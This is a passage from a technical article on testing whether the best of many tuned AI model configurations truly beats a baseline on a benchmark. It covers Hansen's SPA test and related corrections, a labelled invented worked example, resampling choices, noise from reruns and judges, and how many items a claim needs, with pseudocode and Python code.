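Hansen compared the SPA test with the Reality Check on simulated data, where the true differences are known. One setting had 200 observations and 100 candidates. One candidate was truly better than the comparison system, and many were poor. At the 5% level, the Reality Check detected the improvement in 0.6% of repetitions and the SPA test in 84%.

The Reality Check's 0.6% rejection rate is below the 5% allowed when there is no improvement at all, so statisticians would call the test biased. A developer with a real improvement and a long list of failures could almost never have demonstrated the improvement with this test. A high p value from the Reality Check is therefore weak evidence against a claim when the search included many bad configurations. A low p value is still good evidence for the claim, because the assumption about poor candidates makes the test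 harder to pass.

With 200 observations, Hansen's test also rejected true null hypotheses slightly too often. Two features of the method contribute to this, and a simple calculation shows their rough size. Suppose 100 independent candidates all equal the comparison system and their differences are normally distributed. Candidates that look poor only by chance raise the error rate from 5% to about 5.2%. The estimated standard errors have a larger effect and bring it to about 6%. The candidate with the largest test statistic tends to be one whose standard error was estimated too low, and the bootstrap doesn't reproduce this effect because it reuses the original standard errors. Both problems shrink as the number of items grows, but on a benchmark of 200 items, a p value of 0.045 is borderline.

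### The inflation forecasts

Hansen then applied the test to forecasts of annual US inflation. The comparison system was a random walk forecast, which predicts that inflation will stay at its latest value. The candidates were forecasts from thousands of regression models.

| Candidates | SPA p value | Uncorrected p value of the best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 352 forecasts in a separate set | 0.048 | 0.006 |
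| Those 352 together with 3,304 others | 0.100 | 0.006 |

For the 3,304 forecasts alone, the p value was 0.741, so the test found no evidence that any of them beat the random walk. Among the 352, it found evidence that at least one did, but the result was barely significant at the 5% level. The best results came from models with a Phillips curve structure, which links inflation to unemployment or other measures of spare capacity in the economy.

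Adding the 3,304 forecasts to the 352 left the best forecast and its uncorrected p value unchanged, but the wider search raised the corrected p value from 0.048 to 0.100. An economist who had tried all 3,656 forecasts could have hidden this increase by reporting only the 352.

Hansen's test raises the p value far less than a Bonferroni correction would. Bonferroni multiplies 0.006 by 352, which gives 2.1 and is therefore capped at a p value of 1. Under the Šidák formula, about 8 independent candidates would produce the same correction as Hansen's test for the 352 forecasts, and 17 or 18 would for the 3,656. These numbers are small because many of the forecasts were similar to one another or clearly poor.

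The early program also prints an uncorrected figure of this kind for the best model, but Hansen and colleagues warn in the manual against reading it as a p value.

### Pointwise and uniform validity

Later work has questioned the strength of the test's mathematical guarantee. A test is pointwise valid at the 5% level if, in each fixed situation where the null hypothesis holds, its rejection rate settles at or below 5% as the number of items grows. The number of items needed can vary between situations, and there may be no number that is enough for all of them. Uniform validity requires that, beyond some number of items, the rate be at most 5%, apart from a negligible margin, in every such situation. Kim calls uniform validity the gold standard and notes that White and Hansen dealt only with pointwise validity.

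The pointwise argument for Hansen's bound relies on every truly worse candidate eventually falling far below the bound. On an actual benchmark, some candidates may be worse by so little that they land on either side of it by chance. A search over prompts can easily include many of these, because small changes in wording often produce small changes in ability.

This gap in the proof doesn't show that the test fails. Corradi and colleagues note that Andrews and Soares (2010) obtained uniform results for a closely related method by letting the true differences shrink towards zero as the sample grows. Kim suggests that the theory has lagged for predictive ability tests because forecasts are dependent over time. A benchmark with independent items doesn't have that complication.

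The upper p value is calculated without sorting candidates into equals and poor ones, so mistakes in that disputed step cannot affect it. If both the upper and consistent p values are below 0.05, the rejection doesn't depend on the sorting. If only the consistent p value is below 0.05, and only slightly, it is sensible to ask for more items before accepting the claim.

### Song's hybrid test

Song looked for a way to increase power without sorting the candidates. Tests based on the largest difference perform worst when one candidate is slightly better than the comparison system and most of the others are much worse. Song therefore adds a second statistic,

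S = min(max tₖ, max(−tₖ)),

which is large only if some candidate leads the comparison system by a wide margin and some other candidate trails it by a wide margin. The hybrid test rejects the null hypothesis if either the largest tₖ or S exceeds its own critical value. Song proposes giving half of the 5% error rate to each. The critical values come from a bootstrap in which all candidates equal the comparison system, as in the Reality Check.

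Song tested 3,654 forecasting methods against a simple average of past returns, using data for the S&P 500 share index from 2003 to 2008. The hybrid test gave much lower p values than White's test or Hansen's. In simulations, it performed about as well as the other two and sometimes clearly better.

Kim shows that these lower p values may be too low. The largest tₖ tends to be highest when all candidates equal the comparison system, but S does not. Suppose there are two candidates with independent errors, one equal to the comparison system and one so much worse that it is certain to trail far behind. S is then the tₖ of the equal candidate. The bootstrap treats both candidates as equal to the comparison system, in which case S exceeds a level x only if one candidate's tₖ is above x and the other's is below −x. If each candidate's tₖ exceeds x with probability q, this happens with probability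 2q². Setting 2q² to 2.5%, the half of the 5% error rate allotted to S, gives q = 11.2%. Because S actually exceeds x with probability q, a test that should reject at most 5% of the time rejects at least 11.2% of the time, even though neither candidate is better than the comparison system. At the 1% level, the rate is at least 5%.

This problem doesn't disappear with more items. Kim proves that the hybrid test over-rejects at some significance levels whenever at least one candidate equals the comparison system, at least one is worse, and their errors are independent. The levels affected depend on the mix of candidates, which a developer can't know. With 100 candidates and Song's equal split, the 5% level is affected if 39 equal the comparison system and the rest are worse, but not if 29 do. Kim also proposes a modified hybrid test that is pointwise valid, but shows that it isn't uniformly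 valid.

A claim that passes the hybrid test but fails Hansen's should therefore not count as established. Any extra power in the original hybrid test may come from false alarms.

### Candidates that hardly differ from the comparison system

Studentizing works poorly when a candidate and the comparison system give almost the same results. The paired differences are then nearly all zero, and the ratio of the mean difference to its standard error is unreliable because both are close to zero. Economists face the same problem when they compare overlapping models, where the variables that distinguish two forecasts turn out to have no predictive value.

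Corradi and colleagues solve it by adding a small amount of random noise to each candidate's difference and a matching amount to its standard error. The noise shrinks as the sample grows. If the difference has a normal amount of variation, the noise has little effect. If the variation has almost vanished, the noise dominates and gives the ratio a known distribution. Their test adds up the squares of the positive ratios instead of taking the largest ratio, and they prove that it is uniformly valid.

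They compared their test with Hansen's on simulated forecasts from 15 models, with 100 to 300 evaluation periods. When all the models were equally good but distinct, Hansen's test rejected 4.8% to 9.2% of the time at the 5% level, and theirs rejected 4.0% to 5.9% of the time. When the models overlapped, the rates were 3.5% to 7.0% for Hansen's test and 2.6% to 4.8% for theirs. With 100 periods, their test had 66% to 70% power and Hansen's had 84% to 88%, though part of that difference reflects Hansen's higher rate of false alarms. With 300 periods, both tests almost always found the better model. The forecasts were dependent over time, so these figures don't carry over directly to independent items, but they support caution about borderline p values.

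Because of the added noise, the result depends on the random numbers if the candidates hardly differ from the comparison system. Corradi and colleagues point out that, in that case, 5% of researchers with the same data would reject the null hypothesis and 95% would not. A developer could then search over random seeds as well as prompts, so anyone who uses this test should fix the seed in advance.

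A candidate whose results match the comparison system's on every item has a standard error of zero. The analyst can leave it out of the calculation because it has no lead to test, but should keep it in the log. Near-duplicates need more care. Suppose a candidate differs from the comparison system on only 3 of 400 items and gets all three right where the comparison system is wrong. Its lead is 0.75 points, or 1.74 standard errors. For this candidate alone, a normal curve gives a p value of 0.041 and the bootstrap gives about 0.08. But if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, all three would favour the candidate 12.5% of the time. The developer should therefore report the p value along with the number of items on which the winning candidate and the comparison system disagree.

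## A worked example on a question-answering benchmark

This example is invented. A developer tunes a language model on a benchmark of 500 questions, each marked right or wrong. The search log lists 20 configurations, each run on all 500 questions. The comparison system, chosen before the search, is the company's previous release with its default prompt. It gets 350 questions right (70.0%), and the best configuration gets 368 right (73.6%).

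| | Comparison system right | Comparison system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Best candidate right** | 319 | 49 |
| **Best candidate wrong** | 31 | 101 |

Of the 500 items, 49 are answered correctly only by the candidate and 31 only by the comparison system. The mean paired difference is therefore (49 − 31)/500, or 3.6 points. The squared difference is 1 on the 80 items where only one system is correct and 0 on the rest, so the variance is 80/500 − 0.036² = 0.159. The standard error is √(0.159/500), or 1.78 points, and the studentized difference is 3.6/1.78 = 2.02.

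When items are scored right or wrong, the studentized difference can be estimated by hand as the net wins divided by the square root of the number of disagreements. Here that is 18/√80, or 2.01.

For a single candidate chosen in advance, the normal approximation gives a one-sided p value of 0.022. The exact p value, which is the probability of getting 49 or more heads in 80 tosses of a fair coin, is 0.028. Both are below 0.05, so a reader who saw only these two systems would have no reason to question the lead.

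### Correcting for the 20 candidates

The winner also has the largest studentized difference of the 20, so Hansen's statistic T is 2.02. The bootstrap then estimates how often the best of 20 candidates would reach 2.02 by luck.

In one repetition, the winner might lead by 4.4 points on the 500 drawn items. Subtracting its original lead of 3.6 leaves 0.8 points, or 0.45 standard errors. Another candidate, with an original lead of 1.0 points and a standard error of 1.9, might lead by 4.6 on the same draw, which leaves 3.6 points, or 1.89 standard errors. If 1.89 is the largest of the 20 results, the program records it. It is below 2.02, so this repetition doesn't count towards the p value. If 1,900 of 10,000 repetitions reach 2.02, the p value is 0.19.

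How many repetitions reach it depends on how strongly the candidates' differences are correlated. A formula that Yang and Chen use for hidden searches shows the size of the effect without any simulation. It assumes that errors are normally distributed, that all m candidates equal the comparison system, and that every two differences have the same correlation r. The corrected p value is then

1 − ∫ φ(h) Φ((T − √r h)/√(1 − r))ᵐ dh.

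Each candidate's error is the sum of a shared part, √r h, and a part of its own. Once h is fixed, the candidates' own parts are independent, so the m-th power is the probability that no candidate reaches T. The integral averages this probability over all values of h.

| Method | Corrected p value | Independent candidates with the same effect | Lead needed to pass at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.022 | 1 | 2.9 points |
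| Correlation 0.9 | 0.07 | 3 | 3.9 points |
| Correlation 0.5 | 0.19 | 10 | 4.7 points |
| Independent differences | 0.36 | 20 | 5.0 points |
| Bonferroni | 0.43 | – | 5.0 points |

The 3.6-point lead is significant only in the first row. In the other rows, the p value depends on the correlation, and at 0.9 it is less than a fifth of its value under independence.

Even a real improvement of this size would usually fail the test. At a correlation of 0.5, a candidate with a true lead of 3.6 points would reach the required measured lead of 4.7 points only about 27% of the time.

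### Why the differences are correlated

Each of the 20 differences is a configuration's score minus the same comparison system's score. If the drawn items happen to be ones on which that system does badly, all 20 differences grow together.

In the simplest case, the comparison system and the candidates have independent errors with the same variance v. Each candidate's difference from the comparison system then has variance 2v, because it combines two errors. Any two differences share the comparison system's error, so their covariance is v and their correlation is v/2v, or 0.5, even though the candidates' own errors are independent.

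The candidates' scores are usually correlated as well. Let a be the correlation between two candidates' scores, and b the correlation between a candidate's score and the comparison system's. If all the scores are equally variable, Yang and Chen show that the correlation between two differences is

r = 1 − (1 − a) / (2(1 − b)).

If a and b are equal, r is 0.5 however high they are, because item difficulty affects both sides of each difference and cancels out. When a search compares prompts for one model with that model's default prompt, r should therefore be near 0.5. If the candidates resemble each other more than they resemble the comparison system, r is higher. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Yang and Chen measured a median correlation of 0.71 between the average scores of models in the same family, and 0.50 between models from different providers. Using these values for a and b gives an r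 of 0.71, and the p value in the example would be about 0.13. For the differences to be independent, a would have to equal 2b − 1. If b is 0.5, the candidates' scores would have to be uncorrelated with each other but moderately correlated with the comparison system's, which is hard to imagine in a search over one model's settings.

The table of results also gives the correlation between two candidates' per-item differences from the comparison system. A candidate can only tie or lose on an item that the comparison system gets right, and can only tie or win on one that it gets wrong. Two candidates therefore never have differences of opposite sign on the same item. Their correlation depends on how many of their disagreements with the comparison system fall on the same items. If each candidate disagrees with it on 80 items, the correlation is about 0.5 when they share 40 of those items and about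 0.9 when they share 72. The SPA test doesn't need this calculation, but it is a useful check on a surprising p value.

### Adding 80 failures

Suppose the full log also contains 80 early configurations that failed badly, for instance because the prompt asked for answers in a format that the scoring program couldn't read. Their studentized differences are all near −5, which means they trail the comparison system by about 9 points if their standard errors are similar to the winner's.

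The winner's lead and T stay the same. The upper p value is calculated as if all 100 candidates were equal to the comparison system. At a correlation of 0.5, this raises the p value from 0.19 to 0.37 and the lead needed to pass from 4.7 to 5.4 points. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the uncorrected p value of 0.022 by 100 and caps the result at 1, so the corrected p value is 1.

Hansen's consistent p value stays near 0.19. With 500 items, the bound for poor candidates is −√(2 log log 500), or −1.91, and the 80 failures are far below it. In the bootstrap, any of them would have to beat its own average by about 7 standard errors to reach 2.02. The 0.19 figure assumes that none of the first 20 candidates is below −1.91. If one were, the p value would have been slightly lower from the start.

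Listing these failures therefore does not weaken the developer's result. But if the 80 had each trailed by only one standard error, the consistent p value would have risen almost as far as the upper one.

### A lead that survives

In a second version of the example, the best candidate wins 63 items and loses 27. It scores 77.2%, a lead of 7.2 points with a standard error of 1.87. Its studentized difference is 3.85, and the uncorrected p value is about 0.00006.

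With 20 candidates and a correlation of 0.5, the corrected p value is about 0.001. Adding the 80 failures hardly changes the consistent p value and gives an upper p value of 0.004. Even the Bonferroni correction, which needs no assumption about the correlation, gives 0.001 for 20 candidates and 0.006 for 100. The conclusion also holds without the normal approximation. A fair coin gives 63 or more heads in 90 tosses about 9 times in 100,000, and multiplying that probability by 100 gives 0.009.

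When a lead is this large, the choice of correction makes no practical difference, and a reader can confirm the claim from the numbers of wins, losses and configurations in the search log. In this example, the SPA test is most useful for leads between about 4 and 5 points, which are not significant under the Bonferroni correction but may be under the SPA test because it accounts for the overlap between candidates.

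At a p value of 0.001, only about 10 of 10,000 repetitions reach T. If none do, the developer should report a p value below 0.0001, not zero.

### Pseudocode and software

The whole test fits in a few lines. D has one row per item and one column per candidate.

```
D    = candidate scores − comparison system's scores
mean = column means of D
se   = column standard deviations of D / sqrt(n)
t    = mean / se
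T    = max(0, largest t)

for each candidate k:
    null[k] = mean[k]  if t[k] <= −sqrt(2 log log n),  else 0

count = 0
repeat B times:
    rows = n item numbers drawn at random with replacement
    star = column means of D[rows]
    z    = (star − mean + null) / se
    if max(0, largest z) >= T:  count = count + 1

p value = count / B
```

Setting every null mean to zero gives the upper p value instead. The draws assume that items are independent and that each configuration ran once.

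The Python library arch is the most convenient existing program. It takes losses as input, so accuracy scores have to be negated. By default, it also resamples runs of neighbouring rows whose average length is the square root of the number of rows. With 500 items, the average run is 22 rows long, so the result would depend on the order of the questions in the file. If the items are independent, the block size should be set to 1 so that each row is resampled separately.

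A less obvious problem is that even with the class's `studentize` option on, as it is by default, arch's source code uses the estimated variances only to help decide which candidates count as poor. The test statistic is still the largest unscaled mean difference, as in White's Reality Check.

Studentizing the differences can change whether a top score survives correction. Suppose a search has only two candidates, with independent errors: the 49-to-31 winner and a new checkpoint. The checkpoint disagrees with the comparison system on 200 items, winning 105 and losing 95, so its lead is 2.0 points with a standard error of 2.8. The corrected p value is 0.043 with studentized differences but 0.12 with unscaled ones, because the noisier checkpoint often reaches the winner's 3.6-point lead by luck.

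Dividing each candidate's differences by their standard deviation beforehand solves the problem. The library then compares studentized differences, and its bound for poor candidates matches Hansen's.

```
import numpy as np
from arch.bootstrap import SPA

# scores: 500 x 20 array, comparison: 500 values (1 = right, 0 = wrong)
D = scores - comparison[:, None]
losses = -D / D.std(axis=0)              # minus sign: lower is better
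spa = SPA(np.zeros(len(D)), losses, block_size=1, reps=10_000, seed=1)
spa.compute()
print(spa.pvalues)                       # lower, consistent, upper
print(spa.critical_values(0.05) * np.sqrt(len(D)))
```

The last line converts the critical values into units of standard errors. With 20 candidates, a correlation of 0.5 and no clearly poor candidates, the consistent critical value should be about 2.64. Multiplying it by the winner's standard error of 1.78 gives the required lead of 4.7 points. Any candidate identical to the comparison system on every item has to be left out first.

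The one small remaining difference from the pseudocode is that arch counts only bootstrap results strictly above the observed one, so it ignores ties. On 500 right-or-wrong items, unscaled leads move in steps of 0.2 points, so ties are common. Ignoring them in the main example would lower the p value by roughly 0.04. Scaling the differences removes many of these ties, but a developer with a borderline result should use the pseudocode.

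The `spa_test` function in the R package forecastdom takes differences with the opposite sign from the ones used here. In the package's example, *Replicating Hansen & Lunde (2005)*, a negative average means that a model did better than the comparison system, so the input has to be the comparison system's accuracy minus the candidate's. The example also sets the parameter q to 0.25, which resamples runs of four rows on average. For independent items, q should be close to 1.

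Two quick checks catch most mistakes in any of these programs. The first is to run the program with the 49-to-31 winner as the only candidate. The p value should be about 0.02, and a value of 0.5 or more means the sign is wrong. The second is to run it on simulated data in which no candidate is better. In an example of this on the arch page, with 500 equally good models, the consistent p value was 0.555. Over 100 repetitions of that simulation, the consistent and upper p values behaved as they should, but the lower p value was small too often.

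### Reporting the result

A report should let readers recalculate the lead and see how large the search was. For the lead that survives, with all 100 configurations in the log, it might read:

The search log lists 100 configurations, all scored on the same 500 items. The comparison system, fixed before the search, is the previous release with its default prompt. The best configuration scored 77.2% and the comparison system 70.0%. The best configuration correctly answered 63 items that the comparison system got wrong, and got 27 wrong that the comparison system answered correctly. Its lead is therefore 7.2 points, with a standard error of 1.9 points. Hansen's SPA test, with studentized differences and 10,000 bootstrap samples drawn item by item, gives T = 3.85, a consistent p value of 0.001 and an upper p value of 0.004. This is strong evidence that at least one of the 100 configurations has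 a higher true average than the comparison system on items like these. The test does not correct the best configuration's 77.2% score for the search.

The software version, the random seed, any excluded runs and the item-by-candidate table can go in an appendix. If another candidate had produced T, the report would have to name that candidate.

For the 3.6-point lead, only the conclusion needs different wording: "The consistent p value is 0.19, so the search did not produce clear evidence that any of the 20 configurations beats the previous release. The test would have required a lead of about 4.7 points." The uncorrected p value of 0.022 is best left out of the summary. If it appears in a table, it should be next to the number of configurations.

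### Published uses on AI systems

Few researchers have applied the SPA test to AI systems. Sodha (2025), in *When Reasoning Fails*, used it to check whether language models could rank Indian shares by their next-day returns better than ridge regression, a simple statistical method. The models received indicators calculated from past prices and trading volumes, such as recent momentum and volatility. Each one-month test period followed a 48-month training period, with 5, 11, 21 or 36 shares to rank.

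Sodha tested six candidates against ridge regression, the comparison system. Two used GPT-4o mini, one with its raw predictions and one with predictions rescaled to the typical size of past returns. Three used GPT-5 with a reasoning budget of 512 tokens, in raw, rescaled, and rescaled and blended versions. The sixth was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The loss was 1 minus the rank correlation between predicted and actual returns. Trading days take the place of benchmark items here, so Sodha used the stationary bootstrap.

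| Shares to rank | Largest studentized difference | SPA p value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 21 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 36 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The test found no evidence that any candidate ranked shares better than ridge regression. It would have found none even without the correction for searching, because studentized differences this small would have given p values of 0.26 to 0.29 for a single candidate chosen in advance. Sodha's written summary mentions possible rejections or near-rejections for 5 and 11 shares, but the p values of 0.63 and 0.74 are far too high for either.

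The study also shows why a report should state the direction of a difference. A separate test of squared prediction errors gave p values below 0.01 for all five language-model candidates at every number of shares. Sodha calls these results significant improvements on ridge regression in one place, but says elsewhere that ridge regression was seldom beaten. The test is two-sided, so a small p value could mean that a candidate did better or worse than ridge regression. The SPA test avoids this ambiguity because it is one-sided, provided the losses have the right sign.

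There appears to be no published SPA audit of a general AI leaderboard. Existing audits use other methods. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, for example, uses a paired bootstrap to find the set of models that could plausibly be the best.

An SPA audit of successive record claims would probably reject few null hypotheses. Xu and colleagues counted 13 increases in the top score on SWE-bench Verified during 2025, with a median of 0.8 points. That benchmark has 500 tasks, as in the example above, so the median increase was 4 tasks. A lead of 4 tasks is not significant at the 5% level, even without correction for a search. In the most favourable case, 4 wins and no losses, the one-sided p-value is 6.25%, the chance that a fair coin gives four heads in a row.

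## Choosing what to resample and how many questions are needed

The bootstrap gives a sound p value only if its resamples vary the way new data would. Hansen resamples runs of consecutive periods, which suits forecasts, but the order of questions in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary. The analyst needs to choose what to resample based on which questions tend to be answered correctly or incorrectly together.

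### Single items, groups and fixed mixes

Drawing single rows of the table, as in the worked example, is right only if the questions are independent, and in many benchmarks they are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of one score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose by a factor of 1.88.

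The increase depends on the size of the groups and on how similar the results within a group are. If each group has g items and the results on two items from the same group have correlation w, grouping multiplies the variance by

1 + (g − 1)w,

which survey statisticians call the design effect. The standard error grows by its square root.

For the SPA test, w is the correlation between paired differences. It is usually smaller than the correlation between scores, because a hard passage tends to be hard for both systems. But even a small correlation can matter when groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, whose 14 subjects average 859 questions each. The median correlation was 0.001, yet the median design effect was 1.88. For one pair, whose gap came mostly from a few subjects, the correlation was 0.036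 and the design effect was 31.5.

The analyst can draw whole groups with replacement and include all their rows. Whether to resample this way depends on the claim. A claim about reading comprehension covers passages that are not in the benchmark, so the passages should vary from draw to draw. If the claim is about these 14 subjects in these proportions, the mix of subjects should stay fixed, so the analyst draws rows separately within each subject.

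| Items and claim | What to draw |
|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | Single rows |
| Several questions per passage, or translations of one problem | Whole passages or problems |
| Tasks from several code repositories, claim covers other repositories | Whole repositories |
| Tasks from several code repositories, claim covers only these | Rows within each repository |
| Average over several benchmarks | Rows or groups within each benchmark |

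Ordinary error bars can be wide enough even when correlation within groups is high. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, sorted the MATH-500 benchmark into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When a test set consisted of all the problems from 12 randomly chosen combinations, scores varied almost three times as much as with a fixed mix, close to what the design effect predicted. With the mix fixed, ordinary error bars were wide enough. The extra variation came from changes in the mix, so it doesn't affect a developer who always uses the same one.

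The choice of what to resample sometimes makes little difference. Xu and colleagues estimated the inflation in the top SWE-bench Verified score at 1.12 points when resampling individual tasks, 1.20 when resampling tasks within each repository and 1.16 when resampling whole repositories. If a claim passes under one plausible scheme and fails under another, the developer should report both results.

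### When there are few groups

A benchmark with thousands of items may still have too few groups. Qiu tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many problems made from each template by changing the names and numbers. Scores on sets of 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. The same model's scores on two ten-template sets could easily differ by 10 points.

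Drawing whole groups doesn't fully solve this problem, because a few groups are too few to estimate reliably how much groups vary. Intervals from this kind of bootstrap should contain the true score 95% of the time. They did so 97% of the time with 50 templates and 85% with ten. For 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks, they did so 82% of the time with four repositories, 53% with two and 0% with one, because every draw from a single repository returns the same tasks.

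Qiu's remedy is to estimate the correlation from earlier results and widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the same concentrated test sets. For SWE-bench Verified, the public results of three earlier systems were enough to plan the evaluation of a typical new one. Qiu tested the method on single scores, not on the best of many differences. A rough equivalent for the SPA test would be to estimate w from earlier paired differences, divide T by the square root of the design effect, and compare the result with a bootstrap that draws items individually.

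### Averages over several benchmarks

When the headline score is an average of several benchmarks, the analyst resamples questions within each benchmark, then averages the results using the original weights. Pooling all the questions would instead weight each benchmark by its number of questions.

GSM8K supplies 8.6% of the items in Yang and Chen's average but most of the variance, because a benchmark with n items adds variance in proportion to 1/n. MMLU has 14,042 items and GSM8K has 1,319, so if individual items are equally variable across the two benchmarks, GSM8K adds 10.6 times as much variance as MMLU, or 91% of the total. A developer who wants a more precise average would therefore gain most by adding items to the smallest benchmark first.

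The same arithmetic determines how similar the candidates appear. In Yang and Chen's family of five fine-tuned models, two siblings' item-level results correlated at 0.94 on MMLU and 0.40 on GSM8K. Pooling all the items gave about 0.90, but the siblings' average scores correlated at only 0.46 because GSM8K dominates the average.

Yang and Chen then resampled MMLU's 57 subjects as whole groups instead of resampling individual questions, and the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.92. A sample with many law questions, for example, raises or lowers all five siblings' scores together. These shared changes increased MMLU's share of the variance from 9% to 87%.

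Such a change can affect the test's conclusion. Suppose the best of 20 candidates leads by 2.02 standard errors, as in the worked example, and each candidate's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the comparison system's. The corrected p value is then about 0.20 if the candidates' scores correlate with one another at 0.46, and about 0.06 if they correlate at 0.92. The actual change in the p value would be smaller, because drawing whole subjects also makes the candidates more similar to the comparison system. In one pair that Yang and Chen checked, that correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.76.

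In the pseudocode for the SPA test, these lines replace the two that draw rows and calculate `star`:

```
for each benchmark b:
    groups = as many groups as b has, drawn at random with replacement
    rows   = all rows of the drawn groups, repeated as often as drawn
    star_b = column means of D[rows]
star = weighted average of the star_b
```

If items are independent, each row is its own group. `mean` must use the same weights, and `se` must reflect the same design. The simplest way to get `se` is to make all the draws first and then take the standard deviation of each candidate's `star` values. The arch library draws from a single table, so it can't resample benchmarks separately, but it can handle groups of equal size if the analyst first averages each group into one row.

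### Noise from reruns and automated judges

Two kinds of noise affect a benchmark score. Item noise comes from the choice of questions, and rerun noise from the model's answering the same question differently each time. For the average paired difference, Miller gives the variance as

(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n,

where ω² is the item variance of the difference, σ_A² and σ_B² are the two systems' rerun variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs.

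A table with one run per system already contains both kinds of noise, and so does a bootstrap that resamples its rows. Some evaluators instead run a model several times on the same questions and use the spread of the total scores as the error bar. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that this leaves out item noise completely. A model that always gave the same answers would have an error bar of zero, even on ten questions.

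If each system was run several times, the analyst averages its results on each item, puts the averages in the table and resamples items as before. Treating five runs on 500 items as 2,500 independent rows would make the standard error too small.

Repeated runs can improve precision considerably. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that rerun noise was usually larger than item noise. In one comparison of two training methods on SWE-bench Verified, the lead was 1.7 standard errors with one prediction per task and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints.

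Suppose that in the worked example, with 500 items and a variance of 0.159, a third of the variance is item noise and each system's rerun noise contributes another third. Running every system four times reduces the standard error from 1.78 to 1.26 points, and more runs cannot reduce it below 1.03 points. If the correlation between differences stays at 0.5, the lead needed to pass with 20 candidates falls from 4.7 to 3.3 points.

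Rerunning only the comparison system takes fewer runs and still helps, because its noise enters all 20 differences. Nine extra runs would reduce every standard error to 1.49 points and the required lead to about 4.1 points.

Lowering the sampling temperature is not a substitute, because it changes the system under test and may turn rerun noise into item noise. On the coding benchmark CRUXEval, Wang found mostly rerun noise at a temperature of 0.8 and mostly item noise at 0.2. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

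When an automated judge, usually a language model, grades each answer once, the table includes the judge's noise as well as the model's. Xu and colleagues note that an analysis of released grades treats them as fixed, so variation from rerunning the judge needs a separate assessment. The developer can measure this variation by having the judge grade a sample of answers several times. Averaging over new answers, each graded once, reduces both model and judge noise, so regrading old answers makes sense mainly when grading is much cheaper than running the model. Neither method removes a judge's consistent preference for, say, long answers.

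Item-level resampling also misses anything that affects a whole run at once. Wang's example is the random seed used in training, which can shift a model's results on many questions together. That seed adds no noise to a claim about one finished checkpoint, because it is part of the system being tested. To claim that a training method is better, the developer needs several training runs of each method and has to resample those runs as well as the items.

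### When there are few items

The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies using a normal curve to approximate the distribution of an average. The approximation is good with thousands of items but poor with 20. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks with 3 to 100 items and known true scores. Even with 100 items, nominal 95% CLT-based intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, and both methods did badly in paired comparisons and with grouped items.

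Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Wilson interval for a proportion or a Bayesian interval for a single score, and a Bayesian method for paired comparisons. They don't give a minimum number of items for the normal approximation to be reliable, because it depends on the setting. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items, five common paired tests had false positive rates between 3.9% and 6.1% at the 5% level. That is close enough for one comparison, but the best of 20 candidates has to pass a much stricter threshold, where the approximation is less accurate.

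The number of items on which a candidate and the baseline disagree matters more than the total number of items. Suppose the best of 20 candidates beats the baseline on 10 of 60 items, loses on 1 and ties on the other 49. Its lead is 2.9 standard errors, which gives a p value of 0.04 under the normal approximation with a Bonferroni correction for 20 candidates. The exact p value is the chance of getting at least 10 heads in 11 tosses of a fair coin, which is 0.006 before the correction and 0.12 after it.

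This exact test with a Bonferroni correction is a safe fallback for small benchmarks with independent right-or-wrong items. It also shows when a benchmark is too small. With 20 candidates, eight wins and no losses give a corrected p value of 0.08, so a candidate needs at least nine wins. On a 15-problem mathematics competition, that would be a lead of 60 points. (Success or failure rates close to zero bring further difficulties, which arise mostly with safety scores.)

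### How many items a lead requires

Before running anything, a developer can calculate how many items are needed. Suppose a candidate and the comparison system disagree on a share d of items, and the candidate's true lead is δ. The variance of the paired difference is then d − δ², as in the worked example, and the standard error with n independent items is √((d − δ²)/n).

To pass, the measured lead must exceed c standard errors, where c is the critical value. A candidate whose true lead is exactly c standard errors would pass only half the time. For an 80% chance, the true lead has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, since 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. Setting δ equal to (c + 0.84) standard errors and solving for n gives

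n = (c + 0.84)² (d − δ²) / δ².

The table uses d = 16%, as in the worked example. It assumes that the differences have a correlation of 0.5 and that the other candidates are no better than the comparison system. Candidates that are clearly poor hardly count, because Hansen's test discounts them.

| Candidates | Critical value | Items for a 1-point lead | Items for a 3-point lead | Items for a 5-point lead |
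|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 9,900 | 1,100 | 390 |
| 10 | 2.45 | 17,300 | 1,900 | 680 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 19,400 | 2,100 | 760 |
| 100 | 3.05 | 24,200 | 2,700 | 950 |

The number of questions needed depends far more on the size of the lead than on how many candidates were searched. Detecting a lead a third as large takes about nine times as many questions, while going from 10 candidates to 100 takes only 40% more. Detecting the 3.6-point lead in the worked example would have taken about 1,500 questions, three times as many as the benchmark had.

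The number of items needed also depends on the disagreement rate, d. If a reworded prompt changes the outcome on only 5% of items, detecting a 3-point lead among 20 candidates takes about 660 items instead of 2,100. The best estimate of d comes from an earlier run of two similar systems. If there isn't one, Wang offers a rule of thumb that the variance of the paired difference between models of similar ability is close to p(1 − p), where p is their accuracy. At 80% accuracy, that is 0.16.

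For grouped items, the developer multiplies n by the design effect. Adding items to existing groups soon adds little precision. In Qiu's experiment on GSM-Symbolic, going from five problems per template to ten would have reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

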